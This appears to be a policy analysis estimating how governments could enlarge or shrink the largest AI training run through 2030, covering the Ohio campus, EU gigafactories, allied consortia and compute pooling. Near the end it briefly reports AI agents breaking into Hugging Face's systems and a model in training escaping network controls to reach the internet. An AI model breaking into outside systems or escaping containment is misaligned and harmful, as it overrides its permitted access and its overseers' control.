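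The federal government is also speeding up the campus's reviews and permits. In June the campus entered FAST-41, a programme that sets a public timetable for federal environmental reviews and permits. The Permitting Council's *PORTS Technology Campus is Latest to Gain FAST-41 Coverage* (2026) describes the site as a data centre for frontier training. The Army Corps of Engineers leads the federal review, which has already affected the plans. Forster's *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (2026) reports that in November the developer halved the project area in its permit application after concerns about cultural sites.

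FAST-41 does not cover the state and county decisions that the project also needs. Pike County approved a nonbinding term sheet on November 18, and negotiations continue, according to Tackett (2026) in *Pike County Residents Pack Waverly Meeting Over Data Center Term Sheet*. Ohio's power siting board will hold a hearing on December 10 on the first gas plant, of 1.77 GW. A second proposal would add up to 5 GW, according to O'Connell in *Pike County Power Plant for Data Center Gets Dec. 10 Hearing*. The two plants together would supply at most 6.8 GW of the 9.2 GW planned. AEP Ohio is still studying a high-voltage line to the site and has not chosen a route. The Department of Energy says the developer has secured equipment with long waiting times, including high-voltage gear, but its fact sheet does not mention turbines.

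### From 8 GW to a training run

Nvidia expects about 1.5 million of its chips to fill the first 4.25 GW, or about 2.8 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the servers and network. At that rate, the whole campus would hold about 2.8 million chips. The table converts these to H100e using Dean's figure of 550 watts per H100e for Rubin chips, which implies that each chip is as fast as about five H100s.

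8,000,000,000 watts ÷ 550 ≈ 14.5 million H100e

14.5 million × 1e15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 5.0e28 FLOP

| Part of the campus | Expected | Computing power | H100e with Rubin chips | 100-day run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 2028 | 0.8 GW | 1.5 million | 5.0e27 |
| Part that Nvidia guarantees | 2028 to 2030 | 4.25 GW | 7.7 million | 2.7e28 |
| Whole campus | 2032 | 8 GW | 14.5 million | 5.0e28 |

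These figures are probably too low for the later phases. Dean's 550 watts includes cooling and the 8 GW does not, and by 2032 OpenAI will be installing newer chips than Rubin. If the average chip on the finished campus were three years more advanced and efficiency improved 28% a year, the site would have 30 million H100e and could do 1.1e29 FLOP. Training with 8-bit numbers would double every figure in the table.

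Even so, the campus will be built too late to raise the largest run in 2030 by much. By then SB Energy may have finished the 4.25 GW that Nvidia is guaranteeing. If OpenAI devoted all of it to one run on Rubin chips, the run would fall slightly short of 3e28 FLOP, the bottom of the company baseline. But OpenAI says it also needs the capacity for its products. If it gave its largest run 9 to 20% of the finished campus, as it has in the past with its computing capacity, the run would use only 4.5e27 to 1e28 FLOP.

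The site's main advantage for training is that so much power would be in one place. The finished campus could host the 6 GW run that Epoch AI expected developers to spread over several sites. A developer that can already train across several sites would gain less.

The chips will cost far more than everything the two governments have arranged. Nvidia expects $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue each time OpenAI fills the first 4.25 GW with chips. At the same price, chips for 8 GW would cost $280 billion to $375 billion, so Japan's $33.3 billion for power plants is about a tenth of the cost of the first set. Nvidia's price also suggests that the $200 billion machine projected for 2030 will cost more than Pilz and colleagues expected, because they allowed $22 billion of hardware per gigawatt and Nvidia expects $35 billion to $47 billion.

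### Stargate

The US government supported Stargate politically, without public money. In January 2025, President Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle as they announced the private venture, which would invest up to $500 billion in AI data centres over four years. That averages up to $125 billion a year, slightly more than the $122 billion that Berg and Ho calculated for a national project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

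The companies kept control of their own computing, and Congress appropriated no money. The partners have committed to 10 GW at several sites, about half of it in the United Arab Emirates, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data centre in US* (2026). A US national project could not rely on the UAE capacity without another government's consent.

The President's support did not persuade lenders to take on more risk. *Brookfield, NextEra To Build $100 Billion AI Hub* (Kimani, 2026) reports that banks spent more than six months trying to sell $38 billion of construction debt for Stargate campuses in Texas and Wisconsin. Investors worried about relying so heavily on a single tenant, and the banks had to sell at a discount. In Britain, OpenAI paused a Stargate project in April 2026, citing electricity prices and uncertain regulation. It had planned to start with 8,000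 chips and grow to 31,000.

Public support could have helped with both problems. A government guarantee would have made the debt easier to sell, and cheaper power or clearer rules might have kept the British project going. In Ohio, Nvidia provided the guarantee instead and demanded exclusive use of its chips in return.

### How much of this is additional

A forecaster who added Stargate, the Ohio campus and OpenAI's orders from Nvidia would count much of the capacity twice. In 2025, months before the Ohio partnership, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed to deploy at least 10 GW of Nvidia's systems, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia and OpenAI team up on $100B deal*. Nvidia now puts OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 GW through 2030, or 16 GW if it extends its support to the rest of the Ohio campus. The total therefore appears to include Ohio, and probably much of Stargate too, since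 Nvidia is a Stargate partner. SB Energy is also linked to both Stargate and the Ohio campus. OpenAI and SoftBank invested $1 billion in it in January 2026 to support Stargate, according to CNA's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*.

On these figures, OpenAI's plans with Nvidia grew by about 2 GW between the original agreement and the Ohio lease, or by 6 GW if Nvidia takes up its option. So most of the first 4.25 GW could be capacity that OpenAI already intended to build somewhere. The government may not have caused the increase either, because OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly over the same period.

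AEP's chief executive, Bill Fehrman, suggested that federal help was essential when he said that "this type of investment would not be possible" without the partnership. But he was speaking at the deal's announcement, and AEP gains billions of dollars of new transmission lines from it. Meta's 5 GW project in Louisiana suggests that a company can plan a campus of similar size without such a partnership. The Ohio site is also partly on private land.

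The gas generation is the government's most plausible contribution. New power supply takes longer to arrange than a lease, and the trade agreement directed $33.3 billion to it. However, as with a priority order under the Defense Production Act, the turbines may be ones that another developer would otherwise have received.

A rough upper limit is possible for 2030. Suppose that OpenAI's target of 30 GW includes 4.25 GW in Ohio and that OpenAI would have built none of this without federal help:

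30 ÷ (30 − 4.25) ≈ 1.17

The government would then have increased OpenAI's capacity by 17%. Under the company's plans, its largest training run grows about 1.9x a year between 2026 and 2030, so this increase equals about three months of growth. If only 2 GW were additional, the gain would be 7%, or five to six weeks of growth. Newer chips in Ohio would increase both gains somewhat, and delays to the permits or gas plants would reduce them.

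Other federal sites follow the same model. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* lists four, which are Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. At Paducah, the investment firm Brookfield plans a 1.8 GW campus and the power company NextEra plans 2 GW of gas generation, as part of a $100 billion private investment. Kimani gives a target completion date of 2032, so Paducah too will contribute little to a training run in 2030.

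## European gigafactories and proposals for an allied consortium

In Ohio, the US government is helping one company build. Several governments could instead share the cost of computing, as the EU is trying to do with its AI gigafactories, large data centres that the EU, its member states and companies will fund together. The programme has a budget and an open call for bids but no buildings yet. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a much larger partnership, in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models jointly, but it has not been created.

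### What the EU is paying for

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced the gigafactories in February 2025, with €20 billion for four or five sites. Euronews (2025) reported that each would hold about 100,000 AI chips and that private investors would provide around 70% of the money. When the call for bids opened on July 30, 2026, the plan had grown to as many as seven sites and €30 billion.

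The gigafactories' legal basis, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the EU, 2026), lets the EU pay up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment if member states at least match that sum. The consortium that builds the site pays the rest and all the running costs. In return for their funding, the EU and the states receive computing time in proportion to their contributions. The EU can give some of its time free of charge to European projects that develop open frontier models, but researchers, public bodies and small companies also have a claim on that time.

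The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU body that buys Europe's public supercomputers, runs the call for AI gigafactories. Preliminary slides in EuroHPC JU's *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026) give the minimum size of each site in H100 equivalents. The sums in the slides match those in the final call, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*.

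| | Each medium site (up to four) | Each large site (up to three) | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum H100e, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum H100e, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, second phase | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| EU and national money, both phases | €1 billion | €2 billion | €10 billion |

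Only the EU's first €1 billion is firm, as Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out. The other €4 billion depends on the EU's long-term budget starting in 2028, which member states are still negotiating. The private €20 billion is only what officials expect. Public money covers less than a third of the full cost because it pays only for computing equipment. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* lists buildings, network connections, staff and electricity among the costs left to the companies.

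### From chips to a training run

A site with 100,000 H100s could do 3.5e26 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization. With the same number of GB200s, which are 2.53 times as fast, it could do 8.7e26 FLOP. The lower figure is safer because EuroHPC counts H100 equivalents in its slides, so a consortium could meet the minimum for a large site with about 40,000 GB200s.

The Next Web's *The EU’s €20 billion plan for five AI gigafactories is falling apart* puts each site's capacity at 1 GW, far more than the chips need. Even 100,000 GB200s draw about 0.2 GW, including their servers and networking.

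The slides allow about two months between the deadline for bids and the signing of contracts, then up to 18 months to start operating and another 12 months to expand. On that schedule, the first phase opens in autumn 2028 and the second in autumn 2029. If the company baseline grows 1.9x to 2.5x a year from 2e27 FLOP in late 2026, the largest company run will be about 6e27 to 1e28 FLOP when the first phase opens and 1.2e28 to 2.5e28 FLOP when the second opens.

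| Computing used | Opening | 100-day run (FLOP) | Share of the expected largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large site, first phase | autumn 2028 | 1.4e26 | 1 to 2% |
| All seven sites, first phase | autumn 2028 | 7.6e26 | 8 to 12% |
| One large site, 100,000 H100e | autumn 2029 | 3.5e26 | 1 to 3% |
| One large site, 100,000 GB200s | autumn 2029 | 8.7e26 | 3 to 7% |
| All seven sites, 600,000 H100e | autumn 2029 | 2.1e27 | 8 to 17% |

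One large site at its minimum size therefore could not repeat Grok 4's training in 100 days, four years after xAI released the model. All seven sites together would match the company baseline for late 2026, but about three years late. The largest single data centre already had more chips in March 2026 (690,000 H100e) than the seven sites must have combined in 2029. Training with 8-bit numbers would double the FLOP in every row, but companies can also train this way.

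The consortia may build more than the minimum, since EuroHPC gives bids credit for extra chips. At Berg and Ho's price-performance for 2025, the full €30 billion (about $35 billion) would buy 770,000 H100e. If price-performance improves 30% a year, it would buy 1.7 million in 2028, enough for a run of 5.9e27 FLOP, or a quarter to a half of the expected frontier. Scarce memory could easily cancel part of that gain, and the consortia will miss some of it on the chips they have to order before 2028.

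A run across all seven sites is also only a thought experiment. Each site will belong to a different consortium with its own customers, and the regulation requires only the sites within a single gigafactory to work as one technical unit. The public share of computing time is at most a third. On a large site of minimum size, that third could perform 1.2e26 FLOP in 100 days, about six times the compute used to train GPT-4.

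### A call still waiting for bids

The programme initially drew more interest than the European Commission expected. The Commission's *AI Gigafactories* lists 77 informal proposals for 60 sites in 16 countries. By mid-2026, according to The Next Web, about ten groups still planned to bid, and at least two of those were reconsidering.

The original deadline for gigafactory bids was November 12, 2026. In October the organisers moved it to December 3 after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids alone is weak evidence of failure, because bidders for large contracts often wait until the last days. The next extension is stronger evidence. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) gives bidders for medium sites until February 4, 2027, because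 some member states had not finished approving their own contributions. That notice, updated on November 5, kept the December 3 deadline for large sites, but the organisers have since moved it to December 30 to give bidders more time to prepare, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

The Commission still plans to choose the winners in early 2027. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the delay very regrettable and hoped that projects would start within a year. If the consortia sign in November 2027, they could take until spring 2029 to open the first phase and until spring 2030 to finish the second. By then the seven sites' minimum would be 5 to 12% of the expected largest run.

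The gigafactories need customers as well as money. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* finds that only leading AI laboratories generate workloads as heavy as the gigafactories are meant to attract, and Europe has one such laboratory, Mistral. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive has said his company will take part only if industry and government customers guarantee demand. The essay *The AI Gigafactory* reports that experts at an Amsterdam roundtable in March 2026 saw no clear business case.

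One way to fill a site is to rent it to an American cloud company. According to EuroHPC's slides, "international hyperscalers" can be anchor customers and keep control of the capacity they use. Renting to them would earn money, but it would add to the computing of companies already in the baseline.

Companies would probably have built some of the European capacity without the gigafactory programme. The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and had considered leading a German bid, is building its own data centre south of Berlin without waiting for subsidies. SoftBank has announced up to €75 billion of data centres in France, two and a half times the value of the gigafactory programme. Public money is most likely to add to private investment where it gives smaller companies computing they could not otherwise afford, but those companies will not carry out the world's largest training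 run.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, expects training runs to follow the path of particle accelerators. Accelerators became too expensive for universities and then for small countries, so governments paid for them together through CERN, the European physics laboratory. But he rejects CERN as a model because frontier AI has military uses and the partners would have to exclude rivals such as China.

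Belfield's preferred model is the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and several allies help to fund. A lead contractor builds the aircraft with subcontractors from the partner countries, and countries that pay more get earlier access and more of the technology. Belfield puts the programme's initial cost at $400 billion, about the cost of a cluster that could train a model with 1e29 FLOP. He notes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

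The consortium's members would be the United States, Britain, some European allies, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments would borrow their share of the money, and private investors would contribute theirs. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after consulting the others, since voting could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted.

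He ranks the partnership against a company project and a purely American one on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse, second on security, and last on feasibility. These rankings are his judgements, which he presents as a contribution to a debate.

The project would begin with a pilot. The partners would promise to buy the next generation of chips before it exists, because other customers would already have bought the current one. They would then train a frontier model and decide every one to two years whether to pay for a larger cluster. If the early stages went well, chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, or only to the partnership, and companies would join it or train smaller models.

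This last step would affect the size of the largest run more than the other steps would. Suppliers are on course to ship about 33 million H100e in 2026, compared with a world stock of 20 million at the start of the year. A project with first claim on a single year's output would own more computing than all existing data centres combined, without seizing anything. But it would take that computing from the companies' future growth. Belfield acknowledges that going from perhaps four frontier projects to one would concentrate power and could stifle other approaches.

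### The cost table against 2026 figures

Belfield uses estimates for seven generations of models to support the case for sharing costs. The GPT names refer to sizes, not to the products OpenAI has since released, and the dates from 2025 onwards are tentative.

| Generation | Cluster | Cost of cluster | Training run (FLOP) | Cost of run | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | hundreds of H100e | $100,000 to $1 million | 1.9e21 | $10,000 to $100,000 | 2019 |
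| GPT-3 | 1,000 H100e, 1 MW | $10 million to $100 million | 3e23 | $1 million to $10 million | 2020 |
| GPT-4 | 10,000 H100e, 10 MW | $100 million to $1 billion | 2e25 | $10 million to $100 million | 2022 |
| GPT-5 | 100,000 H100e, 100 MW | $1 billion to $10 billion | 1e26 to 1e27 | $100 million to $1 billion | 2025 |
| GPT-6 | 1 million H100e, 1 GW | $10 billion to $100 billion | 1e27 to 1e28 | $1 billion to $10 billion | 2028 |
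| GPT-7 | 10 to 30 million H100e, 3 to 8 GW | $100 billion to $1 trillion | 2e29 | $10 billion to $100 billion | 2030 |
| GPT-8 | 100 million H100e, 100 GW | over $1 trillion | 9e29 | $100 billion to $1 trillion | after 2030 |

The cost estimates agree well with two price checks, partly because their ranges span a factor of ten. Nvidia's expected revenue from the Ohio campus is about $19,000 to $26,000 per H100e. At that price, the GPT-7 cluster would cost between $200 billion and $780 billion. Renting compute for a run of 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP at $1.70 per H100e-hour would cost $1.2 billion to $12 billion, close to the range in the GPT-6 row.

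The power figures are less consistent. The GPT-7 cluster has about 270 to 300 watts for each H100e, half of what Dean expected for Rubin chips. With Rubin chips, it would need 5.5 to 16.5 GW. The GPT-8 cluster has 1,000 watts for each H100e, so the chips would become much less efficient between generations. Belfield took the GPT-7 cluster from press reports about Stargate, and the GPT-8 cluster matches Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster.

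The table dates the GPT-6 generation too late and the following one too early. Grok 4 fits the GPT-5 row exactly, but the company baseline reached the GPT-6 range in 2026, about two years ahead of the table. The table then has training compute rise 20- to 200-fold between 2028 and 2030, or 4.5x to 14x a year. If the company baseline keeps growing at 1.9x to 2.5x a year, it will reach 2e29 FLOP between the end of 2031 and late 2033.

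Private spending has weakened the argument for sharing costs. In 2024 Belfield thought that the richest companies could afford a cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars, but that it would mean "betting the company". Companies are already paying for clusters of the size that was supposed to require a partnership. OpenAI's Ohio campus, at 14.5 million H100e, is within the GPT-7 range. The argument is stronger for the GPT-8 cluster, which would cost about $2 trillion to $2.6 trillion at Nvidia's prices.

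### What allies would add

Allies could contribute few chips. If the United States has 70% of the world's AI computing and China 10%, as in *AI 2027*, everyone else has 20%. Adding all of that to an American pool would enlarge it by 29%, or about two months of growth at 4x a year. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, put the combined American and Chinese share at about 90%. If China has 12%, the rest of the world would add only 13% to the American total, or about one month of growth.

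The allies' factories matter much more, because TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung are based in Taiwan and South Korea, and the Dutch company ASML supplies chipmaking machines. Belfield argues that this gives allies bargaining power, since they could slow a purely American project by withholding supplies. In a partnership, governments could instead coordinate to give one cluster priority throughout the supply chain. The Defense Production Act does not let the US government demand such priority from a memory factory in South Korea.

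An early joint order might even increase the world's total supply of computing. Memory makers hesitate to build factories for demand that may disappear, and they would face less risk if several governments promised to buy the output. An order placed in 2027 could raise production at existing factories from about 2029, but new factories would not be ready until 2031 or 2032.

### Whether one country can afford the frontier

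Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, wrote in August 2026 about countries without a frontier developer of their own. They begin with the US Department of Commerce's order that June requiring Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone, and governments and businesses in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that relying on foreign models is a growing security risk as AI becomes part of cyber defence.

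They doubt that most countries can remove the risk by training their own frontier models, because the cost of doing so grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. Renting enough computing for the late-2026 baseline of 2e27 FLOP costs about $2.4 billion. By late 2030 the cost would be

$2.4 billion × 2^4 ≈ $38 billion

$2.4 billion × 3.5^4 ≈ $360 billion

The second figure is more than 1% of US GDP, so no smaller country could plausibly pay it for one model. However, Woodward and Rogoyski take their growth rate from a 2024 study of past costs, and the company baseline implies slower growth. If rents fall as fast as chips improve, which they did not do in 2026, a run of 3e28 to 8e28 FLOP would cost $7 billion to $28 billion in 2030, an amount that a rich, mid-sized country could afford once.

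Staying at the frontier costs far more than one run. If the final run took a tenth of research compute, as at OpenAI in 2024, the whole research effort would cost $70 billion to $280 billion. The country would also need researchers whom the leading companies want to hire, and chips that those companies have already ordered. Woodward and Rogoyski's conclusion therefore still holds at the lower growth rate, although the price of the largest run is not the main reason.

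Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such countries control how they run AI models and where their data goes, negotiate guaranteed access to foreign models, and keep open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) in reserve. Open models are useful but still behind the strongest closed ones. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke through a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded in six or seven. Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend pooling computing within a region.

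### A European project without the United States

According to Belfield, the European Commission was reportedly considering a "CERN for AI" in 2024, with €100 billion for AI research over five to seven years. He suggests that it could become the core of a joint project by middle powers, combining Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia.

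Suppose that the project spent €20 billion a year, or $23.3 billion, from 2027 and put 80% of it into chips that improve 30% a year from Berg and Ho's 2025 figure. By the end of 2030 it would have

$23.3 billion × 0.8 × 2.2e10 × (1.3² + 1.3³ + 1.3⁴ + 1.3⁵) ≈ 4.3e21 FLOP/s, or 4.3 million H100e

In 100 days those chips could do 1.5e28 FLOP, or 1.1e28 if the project spread the money over seven years. That is 13 to 49% of the company baseline for 2030, provided every chip works on a single model. A project of this size could train a serious model, but its run would not be the world's largest. It would still have about seven times as many chips as the seven gigafactories must install.

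Governments would also have to agree on where to put it. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called the gigafactories' national framing "completely stupid" and said that a successful programme would have to be European and much larger. Some bidders plan to split one gigafactory among several countries. Telia, Nokia and three other companies plan linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. Splitting a gigafactory lets bidders use electricity wherever it is available and gives more governments a reason to contribute, but it also requires fast connections between the sites. EuroHPC's rules for such projects require only one site to be full-sized.

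Reaching agreement also takes time. If the EU keeps to its current schedule, more than four and a half years will pass between von der Leyen's announcement and the gigafactories' second phase. A larger consortium that began at the start of 2027 and moved at the same speed would reach full size in the second half of 2031. Its members would have to agree on how to handle more money and, if they included Asian partners, there would be more governments with different interests.

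Pooling money would also leave the members subject to American decisions. The Commission has signed preliminary agreements with three American companies, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, to help gigafactories get chips. An EU official defended this as a balance between building up European capacity and doing "some AI right now" (quoted in Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies*). According to EuroHPC's slides, sites that buy American chips must comply with any US restrictions on their use. Installed chips would keep working if relations broke down, unlike a model that its developer can switch off, but the second phase would depend on further deliveries. Belfield considers a project without the United States a distant second best, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection and might not risk it by withholding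 their chips.

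## How much to add to the baseline, and with what uncertainty

The table compares the main projects and proposals. Each multiplier is relative to the forecast's own baseline if it has one, and otherwise to the company baseline, which is about 2e27 FLOP for late 2026 and 3e28 to 8e28 FLOP for 2030. A multiplier of 1x means the world's largest run would be no bigger than the baseline.

| Case | Date | Who acts | Channel | Budget or chips | Largest run (FLOP) | Multiplier |
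|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey's ceiling | 2023 to 2024 | US government | money | $200 billion | about 1.7e28 | 10x the company budget |
| Aschenbrenner's last cluster | 2030 | companies, perhaps with the state | all three | 100 million H100e | 3.5e29 | 1x to 10x |
| *AI 2027*, China | August 2027 | Chinese state | pooling, building | 75% of China's compute | not given | 1x |
| *AI 2027*, US | November 2027 | US President | pooling | 50% of world compute | not given | up to 2.5x |
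| Berg and Ho | end of 2027 | US government | pooling, money | 27 million H100e | 2e29 | 16x, of which pooling 4x to 5x |
| Five US developers merged | late 2026 | US government | pooling | 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025 | 7e27 | 3.5x |
| Genesis Mission | from 2025 | US agencies | money | $5 billion | none planned | 1x |
| Ohio campus | 2028 to 2032 | US and Japan, with companies | building | 14.5 million H100e | 5e28 | 1.07x to 1.17x for OpenAI in 2030 |
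| EU gigafactories | 2029 to 2030 | EU, states, companies | money | 600,000 H100e | 2.1e27 | 1x |
| Middle-power project | 2030 | allied governments | money, pooling | €100 billion | 1.1e28 to 1.5e28 | 1x |

The high multipliers are all for projects that do not exist. Carey's multiplier depended on a government being able to outspend companies ten to one, and Berg and Ho's 16x includes the gain from putting every chip into one run, which a company could also do. Among the programmes under way, only the Ohio campus might make the largest run bigger, by a sixth at most.

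### What each channel is worth now

Public money adds little to the supply of new chips while memory is scarce. Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year equals about 24% of what companies now spend on AI. It would raise the supply of new chips by 24% only if chipmakers could fill every extra order at the old price, which they cannot do in 2027. By 2030 they could have expanded their existing factories. If they then met half of the extra demand, the multiplier on the supply of new chips would be 1.12x.

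Companies have also become harder to outbid. Anthropic raised $81 billion, two thirds of a Manhattan-sized annual budget, when its shares began trading on November 19, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The evidence therefore supports a multiplier of about 1.0x for a run in 2027 or 2028 and 1.1x for one in 2030. Public money would add more if private finance became scarce, but the baseline would then be lower.

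Pooling is the only channel that could make the largest run several times larger. Combining the chips of the five largest American developers would make it 3.5 times as large, a little below Epoch AI's figure of four to five times. The multiple would drop to 1.9 if Google's and Anthropic's chips could not join the same run. The gain will also fall if the leaders pull further ahead. OpenAI plans to have about 12 GW at the end of 2027 and expects Anthropic, its closest rival, to have 7 to 8 GW, so adding Anthropic's chips would make OpenAI's fleet only 1.6 times as large.

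A forecaster who also expects a national project to put a larger share of its chips into one run should state that as a separate assumption, because any company could do the same.

Faster building has the longest official record, which is a reason to add little for it. In January 2025 the Biden administration ordered agencies to speed up large data centres and clean power, with what Harris (2025), in *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, called "the full force of the federal government". In July 2025 President Trump replaced that order with one, reproduced by CustomsMobile, that eases federal rules for data centres needing more than 100 MW and offers them federal land. OpenAI and Anthropic made their current plans with the Trump order in place, so the baseline already includes its effect. New measures could help from about 2029, when power may again be scarcer than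 chips. The Ohio campus suggests a multiplier of 1.07x to 1.17x for OpenAI in 2030, and less for the industry.

It is tempting to multiply the three channels together:

3.5 × 1.24 × 1.17 ≈ 5.1x

This counts many chips twice, because a public buyer would mostly take over the five developers' own orders. The Ohio campus belongs in the pool too, since OpenAI is its tenant. It is better to start from pooling alone and then subtract what the project would lose by being public.

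### What can cancel the gain

The first loss is time, because the Defense Production Act no longer allows requisitioning, so a merger of five companies' computing would need their consent or a new law. Congress can move fast in an emergency, as it did in March 2020, but by early December 2026 it had not settled the Genesis Mission's budget for the year. The EU took 17 months to go from announcing its gigafactories to inviting bids.

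A merger could also disrupt the delivery of new chips. Companies would hesitate to order hardware that they might have to hand over, and officials would need time to take over contracts. Suppose deliveries stop for a while, and training on mixed chips at distant sites cuts utilization from 40% to 30%. Without the merger, the company baseline would have grown 1.9x to 2.5x a year during that time.

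| Assumption | Multiplier that remains |
|---|---|
| Five developers pooled | 3.5x |
| and utilization falls to 30% | 2.6x |
| and new deliveries stop for six months | 1.7x to 1.9x |
| and new deliveries stop for a full year | 1.05x to 1.4x |

A full year without deliveries is a pessimistic assumption, because suppliers would want to keep selling. But it shows how quickly growth in private computing can cancel out a one-time gain. A fair estimate for a national project that goes reasonably well is about 2x, with a range from 1x to 3.5x.

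Security work would add further delay. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI had to rebuild the environments in which it trains and tests its own models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Weeks later, many workloads involving its Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure systems. A national project would have to make similar changes for five companies at once, and to a higher standard if it were to keep out foreign intelligence services.

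OpenAI also estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much compute as the monitored activity. If a run consisted entirely of a model attempting tasks and every attempt were monitored, the same chips would do 17% less training. Companies already use compute for monitoring, so only monitoring beyond theirs reduces the multiplier.

Higher chip prices hurt a project that buys chips much more than one that pools them. Using some chips to serve users would greatly reduce Berg and Ho's 2e29 figure, which assumes that the training run uses every chip. The 3.5x needs no further reduction for this, because it already assumes that the project gives its largest run the same share of its chips as OpenAI does.

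A larger run might not produce a better model if the merger slowed research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.5 each year. On that estimate, the gain from merging five developers is worth one year of research. The merged project would have no net gain if it lost a year of progress on algorithms while its researchers moved, waited for security clearances and learned one another's software.

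### The record of large public projects

The Manhattan Project tested a bomb three and a half years after the full-scale effort began, and Apollo met its deadline. Forecasters chose these two projects as models partly because they succeeded, which makes them a biased sample.

*How Big Things Get Done* (Flyvbjerg and Gardner, 2023) draws on more than 16,000 large public and private projects. Only 8.5% met both their budget and their schedule. The average cost overrun was 8% for power lines, 16% for fossil-fuel power stations, 62% for buildings and 120% for nuclear plants.

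These figures suggest that cost overruns would do limited damage to an AI project, because most of the money goes on chips at a known price. Berg and Ho leave 20% of their budget for everything else. If that part overran by 62% and the total budget stayed fixed, it would take 32% of the budget, and the project would have about 15% less compute.

Delay would do more harm, because a project that runs a year late has to be compared with a baseline that is 1.9 to 2.5 times as high. Aurora, a publicly funded supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory, ran years late. The US Department of Energy announced it in 2015 for delivery in 2018, but Intel dropped the chip it was supposed to use, and the laboratory finished installing the processors only in 2023. Companies' projects run late too, so the baseline may be too high, because it relies on OpenAI's stated plans for 2030.

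### How public action could make the largest run smaller

In 2026, the practical question was more often how much to slow down than how much governments would add, and companies acted before governments did. Most forecasts of government involvement estimate only the addition.

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. It also postponed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had given more evidence that its models were safe. On September 20 a model in training got through a gap in OpenAI's network controls and reached the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site IT Home, which cites OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. At the end of November Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run from November to January, a delay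 of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

These were company decisions, so they are part of the baseline's uncertainty. They were also small. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that neither company was stopping. The table shows how delays of different lengths and two kinds of legal limit would affect the largest run at the end of 2030.

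| Event | Largest run, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|
| One delay of six weeks | 90 to 93% |
| One delay of six months | 63 to 73% |
| One delay of a year | 40 to 53% |
| A law that doubles the time each tenfold increase takes, from 2027 | 16 to 28% |
| A cap at the late-2026 level | 3 to 7% |

The first three rows are upper limits on the damage. Chips keep arriving during a pause, so a developer that starts six weeks late can start with more of them, and a single pause in 2026 might not affect a 2030 run at all. A law that slows growth every year is different because developers can't make up the lost growth with later purchases while the law is in force.

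The US government has not imposed such a limit. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the President's new name for AI). Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord at length. Each company promises to put controls on its models during training and use, to have an internal team check that the controls work, to have an outside auditor, and to have a board committee oversee all three. None of these steps limits the size of a training run.

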